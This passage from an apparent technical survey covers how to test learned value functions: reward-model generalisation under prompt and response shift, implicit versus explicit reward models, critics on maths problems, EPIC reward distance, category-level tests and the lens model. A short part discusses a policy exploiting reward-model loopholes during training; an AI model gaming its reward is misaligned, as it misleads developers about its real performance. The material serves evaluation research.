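An evaluator without the training data may not know how far a case is from it. LeVine and colleagues tried to recognise shifted cases from the two scores alone, r_A and r_B, using the energy score −log(e^r_A + e^r_B), which is high when both scores are low. When a random shifted case was compared with a random familiar one, the shifted case had the higher energy score about 73% of the time for translated summaries and 63% for translated prompts, where chance is 50%. This signal is weak, and it also depends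 on the arbitrary constant in Bradley–Terry scores, since adding 5 to both scores lowers the energy score by 5.

The study covers one model and one dataset, so its percentages are weak evidence about current reward models. Its design is still useful because it varies prompts and answers separately and measures calibration as well as accuracy.

### Answers from a policy in training

Response shift matters most when developers use a reward model to train a language model, because the training changes the answers. *From Approximation to Emergence* defines the reward-model generalisation gap as the mismatch between how well the reward model predicts preferences on its training distribution and how well it predicts them on the optimised policy's answers. With stronger optimisation, the policy may more often produce lengths and formats, or exploit loopholes, that were rare in the labelled data.

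A fixed test set can't follow this movement, so the evaluator should also take answers from the policy at several points during its training. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) reports such a test on a reward that estimates the probability that an answer is correct. The researchers recorded all 25,600 answers that a small language model produced in each training run and checked them against an answer key that the reward had not seen. Throughout 100 training steps, the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true share of correct answers, so the policy didn't find a way to get more reward than its accuracy justified. This is good evidence for that setting, but it comes from short runs on problems with an answer key, which most uses of reward models don't have.

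*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compares reward models that give only a verdict with ones that reason in writing first, and finds that higher accuracy on familiar data doesn't necessarily lead to better policy training. One possible explanation is that the written reasoning fits the training labels but becomes unreliable as the policy changes. The paper treats this as a hypothesis, partly because the judge that supplied the reference values could also have different preferences on the new answers.

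### Explicit and implicit reward models

Some developers do without a separate reward model. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), they train the language model itself on the comparisons, and the result contains an implicit reward model:

r(x, y) = β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the trained model assigns to answer y after prompt x, π_ref is the reference model, usually the one that training started from, and β is a constant. An answer scores highly if training made it much more probable. Evaluators need the probabilities from both models to calculate this score for an answer of their choice, so an interface that returns only text is not enough.

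Lin and colleagues compared implicit reward models with explicit ones trained on the same data, using three language models with 2 to 7 billion parameters and three training datasets. They trained each reward model on one dataset, then tested it on held-out pairs from that dataset and on five other datasets, using three random seeds. The explicit model was more accurate in 52% of the comparisons on familiar data, which is practically a tie, and in more than 90% on unfamiliar data. The paper reports that the implicit models' accuracy dropped by 3% on average under shift, and by 7% at most, so the difference is consistent but not large. The explicit models also did better in the tests that isolated prompt shift and response shift.

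They then used each kind of reward model to label new answers for two further rounds of training. The language model's win rate against GPT-4 on an instruction-following benchmark started at 10.1%. It rose to 13.9% with the explicit reward model and 11.1% with the implicit one. A held-out test on the original data would have given little reason to prefer either reward model.

Researchers at Princeton and the University of Illinois investigated the cause in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) and found that implicit reward models rely more heavily on superficial cues in the tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes. If a function depends on particular words, testing it on paraphrases should reveal the problem, while testing it on new topics in familiar wording may not.

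### Critics on harder problems

An evaluator can often produce reference values for a critic by running the same case repeatedly. In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) studied critics that predict, from a partial solution to a mathematics problem, the probability that a particular language model will reach the right answer. They had that language model continue each partial solution 16 times and used the share of correct endings as the reference value, so 4 correct endings would give 0.25.

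They compared a conventional critic, which returns a number immediately, with their generative critic, which writes out its reasoning and then gives a score from 0 to 10 that they divide by 10. They trained both on DeepScaleR, a collection of mathematics problems, and tested them on easier problems (Math500), harder ones from a 2024 competition (AIME24) and general science questions (GPQA). The table gives the mean squared error and the researchers' own descriptions of the shift.

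| Test set | Shift | Conventional critic | Generative critic | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | None | 0.067 | 0.053 | 20% |
| Math500 | Mild | 0.131 | 0.080 | 39% |
| AIME24 | Moderate | 0.052 | 0.025 | 52% |
| GPQA | High | 0.058 | 0.030 | 49% |

Both critics had smaller errors on the AIME24 competition problems than on the familiar problems, probably because the language model fails at most AIME24 problems from any starting point. Most reference values would then be close to zero, and a critic could do well by always predicting failure. Errors are therefore comparable between critics on the same dataset, but not directly across datasets. The generative critic had smaller errors than the other critic on all four datasets, by a wider margin on the three unfamiliar ones.

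The reference values contain noise. If the true probability of success is 0.5, the share of successes in 16 attempts has a standard deviation of 0.125. Even a perfect critic would then have a mean squared error of about 0.016, a large part of an error like 0.025. The noise adds equally to both critics' errors, so the percentages in the table probably understate how much better the generative critic was. The AIME24 result also comes from few problems. The researchers used 30 solutions to each to get enough cases, but solutions to the same problem are not independent evidence.

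A separate test of ranking used 1,024 problems, each with several possible next steps, and the critic had to pick the step with the highest reference value. With two candidates, the generative critic chose correctly 71% of the time and the conventional critic 60%. With eight candidates, the figures were 33% and 20%, compared with 12.5% by chance.

A critic's reference values also depend on which model's outcomes it predicts, so the evaluator has to run new continuations when training changes the policy. GPT-5, a much stronger language model, made the same predictions without training and had an error of 0.129, compared with 0.051 for the trained generative critic. The researchers think GPT-5 had too little information about the abilities of the model in question.

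### Simple and flexible models of choice

*The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (2022) studies generalisation in functions that predict how people value lotteries. Each lottery pays one of two prizes with known probabilities. The reference value is the certainty equivalent, the sure amount that a person considers just as good as the lottery. The data come from 44 groups of participants in 14 earlier papers.

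The economists compared standard economic models with two flexible machine-learning methods, including a random forest, which averages many decision trees. Expected utility theory, in the version they used, has one adjustable parameter, for attitudes to risk. Cumulative prospect theory has four, so it can also account for people treating gains differently from losses and weighting probabilities unevenly. When training and test data came from the same group, both flexible methods beat both theories in 38 of the 44 groups. The margin was small, with prospect theory's error averaging 1.06 times the random forest's.

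They then trained each model on one group and tested it on another, for every combination of groups. This time the theories did better. The 95th percentile of the errors was about twice as high for the flexible methods as for the theories. The ranges from the 5th to the 95th percentile overlapped, so a flexible model sometimes transferred well, but its bad results were much worse. Tuning the flexible methods on held-out data from the training group made them transfer worse than leaving their settings at the defaults.

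In 30 of the groups, each from a different country, participants had valued almost exactly the same lotteries. When the economists used only these groups, the difference in transfer error disappeared, so flexibility alone doesn't explain it. The flexible methods predicted new people's valuations as well as the theories did, but were worse at predicting valuations of new lotteries.

In a small example from the paper, the training data contain one lottery, with an even chance of 10 or nothing, which people value at 3. Expected utility theory and a decision tree can both fit this exactly. If a new group values the same lottery at 4, both are wrong by 1. People value a new lottery, which pays 20 with a probability of 10% and 10 otherwise, at 11. The theory predicts slightly less than 11 because it has a rule for combining prizes and probabilities, while the tree still predicts 3.

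The same distinction applies to reward models, where testing on a new group of raters is different from testing on a new kind of answer. Simple models may not keep their advantage here, because nobody has a theory of good answers as compact as expected utility. Economic models and neural networks can also be combined. *Teaching Economics to the Machines* describes a neural network trained first on data simulated with an economic model and then on real data. This network predicted option prices substantially better than both the economic model and networks trained on real data alone.

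The economists' ways of measuring transfer are useful beyond lotteries. Besides the plain error in the new domain, they calculate a normalised error, which is the plain error divided by the smallest error that any of the compared models could achieve when fitted to that domain. If the smallest achievable error is 1 in one domain and 4 in another, an error of 2 in the first normalises to 2, and an error of 4 in the second normalises to 1. Normalising would help with the critics' deceptively small errors on AIME24. A third measure compares the transferred model with the same model retrained in the new domain, to show how much retraining would help.

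They also calculate how far the results support a forecast for the next domain. Suppose an evaluator has data from n domains, trains on r of them at a time and records the errors on the others. For a new domain from the same population,

P(new error ≤ τ-quantile of recorded errors) ≥ τ(n − r)/(n + 1).

With 44 domains, r = 1 and τ = 0.95, the guarantee is about 91%. With six domains, the number of datasets Lin and colleagues had, it would be 68%. Collecting more cases in each domain doesn't raise these figures. The guarantee requires the new domain to be a random draw from the same population as the others, which is doubtful when a developer deliberately moves into an unusual market.

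### Comparing with a known reward function

Sometimes a complete reference function exists, for instance in a simulated environment whose designers wrote the reward. The evaluator can then compare the learned reward with the true one on any case. But comparing the numbers directly can mislead, because two functions can assign different rewards and still make the same behaviour optimal.

A common alternative is to train an agent on the learned reward and watch what it does. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues point out in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) that this can hide errors. Suppose a user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks A first, then C, then B. The agent goes to A and passes the test. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the state the user likes least.

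"Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions" introduces the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) distance, which compares reward functions directly. It uses rewards for transitions, in which an agent in state s takes action a and arrives in state s′. Multiplying such a reward function by a positive constant never changes which policies are optimal. Neither does potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward, where γ is the discount factor and Φ is any bounded function of the state. Over a long series of steps the added terms cancel, except for −Φ of the starting state, which the agent can't influence.

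The first step of the calculation removes any shaping. It replaces each reward R(s, a, s′) with

R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where the expectation averages over states S and S′ and actions A from distributions that the evaluator chooses.

For example, an agent moves between a hall and a kitchen, and the reward R is 1 for every move that ends in the kitchen. A second reward R′ adds shaping to R, with γ = 0.9 and a potential of 10 in the kitchen and 0 in the hall. The last column shows the result of the first step with the two rooms weighted equally.

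| Move | R | R′ | R and R′ after the first step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall to hall | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Hall to kitchen | 1 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Kitchen to hall | 0 | −10 | −0.5 |
| Kitchen to kitchen | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The second step is to correlate the two adjusted rewards over a chosen distribution of transitions, called the coverage distribution. If the correlation is ρ, the distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which runs from 0 for perfect agreement to 1 for perfect opposition. Positive scaling, the other harmless change, doesn't affect the correlation. In the example, R and R′ have a correlation of 0.71 before the first step, which would give a distance of 0.38. After the first step, the correlation is 1 and the distance is 0.

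Gleave and colleagues prove that a small EPIC distance limits how much an agent can lose by optimising the learned reward instead of the true one, even in a new environment. The limit is proportional to the distance and to 1/(1 − γ), and depends on how well the coverage distribution covers the transitions that the optimal policies make. It can be very loose, since a distance of 0.01 still permits a loss of 16 when γ = 0.99, rewards have a typical size of 1 and coverage is ideal.

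The choice of coverage distribution can decide the result. To show this, Gleave and colleagues designed a reward called Mirage for a maze. It equals the true reward everywhere except near one remote state, where it is higher than at the real goal. They measured its distance from the true reward on transitions from three sources. On an expert's moves, the distance was 0.00005, no larger than the measurement error for the true reward. On random moves, it was 0.017, still lower than for any of the rewards they learned from data. Only a mixture of expert and random moves reached the remote state often enough to give a distance of 0.397. An agent trained on Mirage had an average return of about −30, compared with about −5 for one trained on the true reward.

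The learned rewards in the same experiment were less sensitive, and they ranked the same under all three distributions. Gleave and colleagues recommend a sample that broadly covers all plausible transitions and includes few impossible ones. They add that any black-box test is predictive only for the transitions it visits.

An evaluator needs to run both functions to calculate the distance, but doesn't need to see their weights. Recorded outputs usually aren't enough, because the first step uses rewards for random combinations of states and actions. Some of these combinations can't occur in the training environment, so they don't appear in any record of an agent's behaviour.

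## Testing through the categories a model declares

The tests described so far run the function on whole cases, such as a full summary or a partial solution. Evaluators often have only valuations for broader categories. For example, a company may publish its model's average valuation for each postcode and type of house, or offer a form that accepts only those fields. An evaluator can check these valuations, but a good result is only weak evidence that the function values individual cases correctly.

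### From cases to categories

Let x be the full input for a case and c(x) its declared inputs. The map c drops everything that the declared fields don't record, so many different cases end up with the same c(x). A category is the set of all cases that share one value of c(x), say k. The error on a single case is e(x) = V(x) − R(x), where V is the learned function and R gives the reference values. A test at the resolution of the declared inputs compares two averages in each category:

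E[V(x) | c(x) = k] − E[R(x) | c(x) = k] = E[e(x) | c(x) = k]

The right-hand side is the average error in category k. If it is zero, the function's overvaluations and undervaluations cancel out, but each can be any size.

Suppose a reward model marks answers from 0 to 10, and its developer reports the marks by topic and length. One category is short medical answers. Half of these are cautious and correct, with a reference value of 8, and half are confident and wrong, with a reference value of 2. The reward model has learned to favour a confident tone, so it gives the correct answers 2 and the wrong ones 8. The average mark and the average reference value are both 5, so the category test detects no error, although every mark is wrong by 6.

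A larger sample doesn't help, because a million answers in the same proportions also average 5. Comparing the spread of the marks with the spread of the reference values doesn't help either, since both consist of equal numbers of 2s and 8s. The evaluator can see the error only by comparing V(x) with R(x) for the same answer.

### Errors between and within categories

The law of total variance gives the size of what the test misses. It splits the variance of the errors over all cases into two terms:

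Var(e) = Var(E[e | c]) + E[Var(e | c)]

The term Var(E[e | c]) measures how much the average error differs from category to category. The term E[Var(e | c)] measures how much errors vary inside a category, averaged over the categories. The category test can't see this within-category term, because it uses only the averages E[e | c]. Adding the square of the overall average error to both sides gives the mean squared error:

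E[e²] = E[(E[e | c])²] + E[Var(e | c)]

Suppose the reward model also marks an equal number of short legal answers, each with a reference value of 6 and a mark of 7. The errors are −6 and 6 on medical answers and 1 on legal ones, so the mean squared error is (36 + 1)/2 = 18.5. The category test finds average errors of 0 and 1, which account for 0.5 of this, and the other 18 is the within-category term.

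The test can also miss ranking errors. Legal answers average higher than medical ones by both the reference values (6 against 5) and the marks (7 against 5), so the reward model ranks the two categories correctly. But it gets every comparison between a medical and a legal answer wrong. The reference values put a correct medical answer (8) above a legal one (6) and a wrong medical answer (2) below it, while the reward model gives the correct medical answer 2, the wrong one 8 and the legal answer 7.

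Calibration tests, which use the model's own output as the category, have the same limitation. *Beyond calibration* (2022) studies classifiers, which predict the probability that a case belongs to some class. Among the cases that a calibrated classifier scores at 0.7, the true probability could be 0.9 for half and 0.5 for the rest. The paper calls the loss from this variation the grouping loss, and uses the law of total variance to show that a finer division of the cases reveals part of it.

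### When the mix changes

Errors that cancel in one mix of cases may not cancel in another. Suppose the developer switches to a newer language model, and 90% of its short medical answers are cautious and correct. The reward model, the topic and the length stay the same. The average reference value rises to 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 2 = 7.4, while the average mark falls to 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 8 = 2.6. A developer relying on the marks would conclude that the answers had become much worse, when they had improved a lot.

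If a share p of the answers is correct, the average error is 6 − 12p, which is zero only when p = 0.5. In any category with two kinds of case, a change in the mix changes the average error by the change in share times the difference between the two errors. Here the share rose by 0.4 and the errors differ by 12, so the average error changed by 4.8. The original test did not reveal the difference between the two errors.

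Using the function to select cases also changes the mix of right and wrong answers. If someone draws two short medical answers from the original half-and-half mix and keeps the one the function marks higher, the kept answer is wrong three times out of four. Its average reference value is 3.5, compared with 5 for an answer picked at random.

### Three meanings of "out of sample"

People may call a test "out of sample" when its cases are new but come from familiar categories, when they combine familiar categories in a new way, or when they differ in something that no category records. The table shows what an evaluator can learn in each situation by averaging the function's values within categories and by querying the function through its declared inputs.

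| What is new | Example | Averages by category | Queries through declared inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases in a known category | A short medical answer written after training | Test the average over the new cases | Return the same value as before |
| A combination of known categories | Long medical answers, when training included only short medical and long legal ones | Test the average, if such answers are available | Return a value for the new combination |
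| Something no category records | Answers with a different tone | Mix its effect with everything else, and miss it if errors cancel | Can't express the difference |

Querying a function through its declared inputs is most useful for testing new combinations, because an evaluator can compare the value of every pairing of topic and length with an average reference value. This test can be demanding when the function receives only the declared inputs. In the study of lotteries, the models received only the prizes and their probabilities, so these inputs described any new lottery completely.

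For most functions, though, the declared inputs leave out some important differences, such as the ink marks that misled the skin-lesion classifier. A test grouped by the patient's age and the lesion's position would have the same categories with or without ink, so a tester couldn't use them to ask what happens when the ink is absent.

### Querying with a bare category

A query about a category itself, without a particular case, often doesn't return the average of the function's values over that category, because something has to fill in the missing details. An online form may use defaults, while a language model's answer depends on what is associated with the description in its training data.

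The reward model in the example returns 2 for "short medical answer" if the details describe a cautious answer and 8 if they describe a confident one. A function that averages its own values over an assumed mix of the two could return anything in between.

Filling each missing field with its average value doesn't generally solve this. The polynomial V₂ from the first section returns 1 at x = 1 and 29 at x = 5, which average 15, but it returns 3 at the average input, x = 3. The average output and the output at the average input agree in general only if the function is linear in the missing inputs.

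A bare-category query therefore tests the function's values and its assumptions about the missing details together, and errors in the two can cancel. Suppose that 90% of short medical answers are correct, and that the reference values are 8 for correct answers and 2 for wrong ones, so the average is 7.4. A function that values correct answers at 2 and wrong ones at 8, but assumes that 90% of them are wrong, returns 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8 = 7.4. It passes the test exactly, although its values and its assumed mix are both backwards.

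### Held-out pairs and new outcomes

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, apply tests of this general kind to the preferences of language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and had 23 language models choose between pairs of them. They then fitted a utility, a number for how strongly the model prefers an outcome, to each description. Their Thurstonian model gives every outcome a mean utility μ and a variance σ²:

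P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the predicted probability is Φ(1), or about 84%.

For GPT-4o, the fitted utilities predicted 92.0% of held-out choices correctly, compared with 50.3% when Mazeika and colleagues fitted utilities to random answers. The held-out choices were new pairs of the same 500 outcomes used in the fit. Of the 124,750 possible pairs, the fit used 8,965, so each outcome appeared in about 36 comparisons, and the test used a random sample of the rest. The fit consists of 1,000 numbers, a mean and a variance for each outcome, so it can't predict a choice that involves any other outcome.

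Suppose a language model prefers a horse to a kayak, and a kayak to $10. The fit then predicts that the model prefers the horse to $10. Mazeika and colleagues use the accuracy of many such predictions to show that the model's choices follow a consistent order. The accuracy doesn't show that the utilities are correct by any outside standard, or that anyone could predict the value of an outcome not on the list. The fit is a surrogate in the sense used earlier, and the test measures how well it imitates the language model.

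Biologists face the same problem when they predict whether two molecules interact. *An integration of deep learning with feature embedding for protein–protein interaction prediction* uses a scheme by Park and Marcotte that groups test pairs by whether both proteins, one or neither also occur in the training data. The held-out pairs in "Utility Engineering" correspond to the first group, because both items in each pair also occur in training. For drugs, *Evaluation of knowledge graph embedding approaches for drug-drug interaction prediction* reports low scores when the test drugs are absent from training, but describes these scores as realistic for drugs with little interaction data. *On the robustness of generalization of drug–drug interaction models* tests its models on random splits, on pairs with one unseen drug and on pairs with two.

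The distinction matters more for another experiment in "Utility Engineering", because Mazeika and colleagues say its results generalise to new scenarios. They trained a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to choose as a simulated citizens' assembly would. Its agreement with the assembly's majority on test questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. But the 12,746 questions, 80% of which were used for training, came from only 373 outcomes. Each outcome appeared in about 68 questions on average, so a random split would put almost every outcome in the training set.

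The 90.6% is therefore mainly evidence about new pairs of outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues also found less political bias in the model's preferences between policies, which is better evidence of generalisation if those policies weren't among the training outcomes. A more direct test would set aside, say, 50 outcomes before training and then test the model only on pairs of these. This would require only the assembly's choices and queries to the language model.

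Utilities that predict held-out pairs well may not predict behaviour either. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fits utilities in the same way and uses held-out accuracy as a sanity check, with all 28 fits scoring above 85%. It then gives language models tasks framed as a competition, telling them that a sponsor will fund a certain outcome if their work wins. The paper compares the work done for high-utility and low-utility outcomes and reports a gap between the fitted utilities and behaviour. The fit and the competition use the same outcomes in different contexts, but the outcome descriptions don't include the context. However, Mazeika and colleagues found that the largest models chose their highest-utility option in more than 60% of open-ended questions.

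### Missing details in short descriptions

The outcomes in "Utility Engineering" are bare categories. "You receive a horse" leaves out the horse's age and health, and whether the recipient has anywhere to keep it. Mazeika and colleagues tested directly whether language models value such descriptions consistently with the cases they cover. For example, they compared the utility of "A Democrat wins the U.S. presidency in 2028" with the expected utility over individual candidates. The gap was generally smaller for models that scored higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge (correlation −0.68).

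This suggests that more capable models fill in the details in a way that fits their other preferences, but it doesn't show that those preferences are right. The reward model in the example would pass the same test if it returned 5 for an evenly mixed category, since 5 is the average of its values, 2 and 8.

The paper's best-known results depend on missing details too. To calculate exchange rates between lives in different countries, Mazeika and colleagues fitted the curve

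U_X(N) = a_X ln(N) + b_X

to GPT-4o's utilities for outcomes that involve N people from country X. They then looked for numbers of people that give equal utility. If two countries have the same slope a, the exchange rate is e^((b_X − b_Y)/a), so a difference of 2.3a between the constants gives a rate of 10 to 1. They report that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan.

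They interpret this as a bias in how GPT-4o values human lives. The name of a country may instead change what the model assumes about the people's ages, their circumstances or the danger they face. An evaluator could distinguish the two explanations by stating these details and changing only the country. If the exchange rate stayed near 10 to 1, the assumed details would be a much less likely explanation.

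Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that their prompts don't set a common baseline, so a model that treats cancer as already cured may give a low utility to the observation that it has been cured. They report that this caused little distortion in practice. They also repeated the comparisons in seven languages and with different spelling, phrasing and option labels, and the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini stayed highly correlated. These checks make it unlikely that the results depend on the exact wording, but they can't rule out an effect of assumed details, because a model may assume the same details in every language.

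### Several orderings behind one utility

The fitted utilities also leave out the order of the options, which is part of the full input. When Mazeika and colleagues offered GPT-4o a choice between $3,000 and a car, it picked whichever came first, so its preference averaged over both orders is 50%. They argue that it picks the first option to express indifference. When the amount was $10,000 it chose the money in both orders, and when it was $1,000 it chose the car. Averaging seems reasonable here, because the order of the options shouldn't affect their value.

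A 50% preference can also result from strong preferences that conflict across answers. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) propose in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* that a language model may draw on several consistent orderings at different times. If it valued item A at 8 and item B at 2 in half its answers, and the reverse in the other half, fitted utilities would show indifference even though each answer expressed a strong preference.

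Chawla and colleagues had seven language models repeatedly compare items in four tasks, with 50 items in each. In one task, the models chose whom a runaway car should hit. GPT-OSS 20B chose to hit a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured hitting the old woman rather than the athlete. The models' preferences remained inconsistent even when they kept the prompt and the order of the options fixed.

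Their statistical test uses strong stochastic transitivity. If i beats j at least half the time and j beats k at least half the time, i must beat k at least as often as the larger of those two rates. Almost every combination of model and task failed. The condition holds if every item has the same amount of noise, but the fit in "Utility Engineering" gives each outcome its own variance and can violate the condition. For example, with means of 2, 1 and 0 and variances of 9, 0.25 and 0.25, the second item beats the third 92% of the time, but the first beats the third only 74% of the time.

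Failing this test therefore doesn't by itself refute that fit. A cycle like the one with the athlete is stronger evidence against it, because under the Thurstonian formula an outcome with a higher mean always wins more than half the time. Mazeika and colleagues found cycles in fewer than 1% of sampled triads for the largest models, but they used different models and items. The number of orderings Chawla and colleagues inferred also varied by task. Gemma 4 31B, for instance, appeared to have one ordering for the car dilemmas and about three for jokes.

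### When category-level testing is enough

A category test is enough for a claim about averages if the mix within each category stays the same. For example, a developer might track the average quality of one language model's short medical answers to the same kinds of questions each month. A test on a representative sample supports this use even if the marks for individual answers are wrong. The evaluator should take new samples from time to time to check that the mix is stable, because the declared inputs won't show a change.

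Individual errors matter less when the developer makes decisions by category. If the developer must either allow all short medical answers or allow none, the decision depends only on the average value of the answers that will appear. The mix of answers within the category still has to stay stable, unless the reference value depends only on the category. For example, if a postal charge is set by weight band and destination, all parcels in a category have the same correct charge. If the learned function also depends only on those two fields, checking one parcel in each category is a complete test.

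Even when decisions concern individual cases, the average is sometimes enough. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025) shows that for decisions that depend on whether a probability exceeds a threshold, variation around the average matters most when the average is close to the threshold. In the example, suppose showing a medical answer costs 1. Correct answers, worth 8, and wrong answers, worth 2, are both worth showing, so a developer who knows only the average of 5 makes the right decision every time. If showing an answer costs 5, the developer gains nothing on average by showing all of them, but would gain (8 − 5)/2 = 1.5 per answer by showing only the correct ones.

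Following the reward model's individual marks would be worse than either policy. At a cost of 5, the developer would show only the wrong answers and lose an average of 1.5 per answer. A developer who has tested only the category averages would do better to use those averages instead of the marks. With the original mix, giving every short medical answer a 5 produces a mean squared error of 9, compared with 36 for the reward model's marks.

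## Measuring what the declared categories leave out

Two cases are often enough to show that a function uses more than its declared inputs. If two houses have the same floor area, age and postcode, and the function values one at 300,000 and the other at 500,000, the difference must come from something else in the input. A language model that samples its answers can return different values even for the same case, so the evaluator should repeat each valuation first. Recorded outputs are enough for this comparison if the record includes the declared inputs. Over many cases, the variance of the values within each category measures how much the values depend on the rest of the input.

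A large variance doesn't show that the extra information improves the valuations. To test that, the evaluator also needs reference values to compare them with. Researchers in psychology, economics and medicine have developed several ways to make this comparison, mostly to study human judgements, which also depend on things nobody wrote down.

### The lens model equation

Many psychologists study judgement with the lens model, a framework Egon Brunswik proposed in the 1950s. A person predicts something, such as how well a job candidate will do, and the researcher records a set of cues, such as test scores. The researcher fits two linear regressions on those cues, one to predict the person's judgements and one to predict the actual outcomes. For a learned value function, the cues are the declared inputs, the judgements are the function's values, and the outcomes are the reference values.

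Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, give the equation that connects the two regressions:

r = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1 − Re²)·√(1 − Rs²)

- r is the correlation between judgements and outcomes, which psychologists call achievement.
- Re is the correlation between the outcomes and the regression's predictions of them. It is high if the cues determine the outcomes.
- Rs is the same correlation for the judgements. It is high if the person consistently follows a linear formula based on the cues.
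- G is the correlation between the two regressions' predictions. It is high if the person weights the cues in the way that best predicts the outcomes.
- C is the correlation between the two sets of residuals, the parts of the judgements and outcomes that the regressions can't explain.

Suppose G = 0.9, Re = 0.7, Rs = 0.8 and C = 0.3. The first product is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.504. The second is 0.3 × 0.714 × 0.6, or about 0.129, so r is about 0.63. The declared cues account for 0.504 of this, and the remaining 0.129 comes from something the linear formulas leave out.

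C can be positive even without an undeclared input, because the judgements and the outcomes may depend on the cues in the same nonlinear way. For example, houses may lose value as they age but gain it again once they are old enough to count as historic. A function that gets this right will have a positive C even if age is its only input. An evaluator with many cases in each category can rule out this explanation by replacing the regressions with category averages. C then compares how far the function's values and the reference values each lie from their averages in the same category.

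The medical and legal answers from the previous section show how much C can matter. The reward model ranked the two categories correctly, so G = 1. But it gave medical answers worth 8 a mark of 2, and those worth 2 a mark of 8, so C = −1. With Re = 0.23 and Rs = 0.43, the first product is 0.10 and the second is −0.88. Their sum, −0.78, is the correlation between the marks and the reference values.

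### How large C is for human judges

Karelaia and Hogarth collected results from 78 papers published between 1954 and 2006, covering 259 tasks and almost 320,000 judgements. The average r was 0.55 and the average C was 0.05. If the other terms are also average, this C adds only about 0.02 to r.

This average probably understates how much people use unrecorded information. Many experimental papers did not report C, and Karelaia and Hogarth set it to zero for them. They considered this reasonable because of how the experimenters had generated the data. If an experimenter calculates the outcomes from the cues and adds random noise, participants have no other information that could help them predict the outcomes.

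C was larger when people could learn more than the researchers recorded. It averaged 0.13 when participants had to find or infer the cues themselves, compared with 0.03 when the experimenter supplied them. It averaged 0.17 for experts and 0.03 for novices. Despite their larger C, experts were not significantly more accurate overall than novices.

The published version, *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), covers 249 tasks, and its averages may differ slightly. A later review, *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, criticises earlier reviews for not properly correcting for measurement error and other effects of study design. These effects can make C too small. For example, if the part of a person's judgement that the cues don't explain matched the outcomes perfectly, adding random inconsistency of equal variance would lower C from 1 to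 0.71. A learned function that always returns the same value for the same input doesn't have this inconsistency, but noise in the reference values lowers C in the same way.

### Completeness

C shows whether unexplained parts of the valuations and reference values agree. Economists have a different measure, which compares a model's error with the lowest error that any model could achieve with the same inputs. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, define completeness as

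(error of a naive rule − error of the model) / (error of the naive rule − lowest possible error).

Suppose a naive rule has an error of 10, the model has an error of 6, and the best possible error on the declared inputs is 5. The model achieves (10 − 6)/(10 − 5) = 80% of the possible improvement over the naive rule, so it is 80% complete, and a better formula with the same inputs could lower the error by only 1 more. If adding another input lowers the best possible error to 2, the same model is (10 − 6)/(10 − 2) = 50% complete. The error could then fall by 4 more, but 3 of that 4 requires the added input.

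Fudenberg and colleagues estimate the best possible error with a lookup table, which predicts the average outcome in the training data for each combination of inputs. They applied this to 8,906 valuations of 50 lotteries by 179 students. The naive rule, which predicted that people value a lottery at its average payout, had a mean squared error of 103.81. Cumulative prospect theory had an error of 67.38 and the lookup table 65.58, so the theory was 95% complete, meaning that it achieved 95% of the table's improvement over the naive rule. Almost all of the remaining error arose because different students valued the same lottery differently, which no formula based on prizes and probabilities could predict.

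They then added an input. They sorted students into three groups by their answers to a few other lotteries and made a separate table for each group, which had an error of 55.45. By that standard, the original version of prospect theory would be only about 75% complete. (This is a rough figure, because the two tables used different test data.)

Another of their experiments measured the loss from using coarser categories. People made up sequences of eight coin flips that were meant to look random, and the task was to predict the last flip from the first seven. A table with a row for each of the 128 possible seven-flip sequences gave the lowest possible error. A table that recorded only the number of heads achieved 59% of that table's improvement over guessing, and one that recorded only the four most recent flips achieved 36%. The best published theory achieved 14%, so it made poor use of even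 the information in the coarser tables.

An evaluator can apply the measure to a learned value function in two ways. The first is to treat the reference values as the outcomes. If the best possible error on the declared inputs is 5 and the function has an error of 4, its completeness is 120%. No function of the declared inputs alone could score above 100%, so the function must be using other information that reduces its error. A result below 100% is inconclusive, because the function may use helpful extra information but handle the declared inputs badly.

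The other way is to treat the function's own values as the outcomes, which measures how completely the categories describe the function. In the medical and legal example, knowing the category reduces the average squared error of predicting a mark from 5.5, the variance of the marks, to 4.5. Knowing the full answer would reduce it to zero, so the categories are only 18% complete as a description of the reward model. This calculation needs no reference values, so it doesn't test whether the marks are right.

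Lookup tables work only when the data contain many cases for each combination of inputs, and most lists of houses don't. A model can also score high because it is flexible, even if it offers little insight. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) therefore pairs completeness with restrictiveness, a measure of how much a model rules out. For a similar reason, *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) distinguishes the original measure, which uses a theory's best-fitting parameters, from one that also counts the poorly fitting parameters it allows.

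Completeness also depends on which cases are tested. Fudenberg and colleagues tested a model of how people play unfamiliar games. It was 68% complete on one set of games and 97% complete on another, where one action was much better than the rest against an opponent who plays at random. An evaluator who cares about unfamiliar cases therefore has to calculate completeness on those cases.

### What a simple model of moral choices missed

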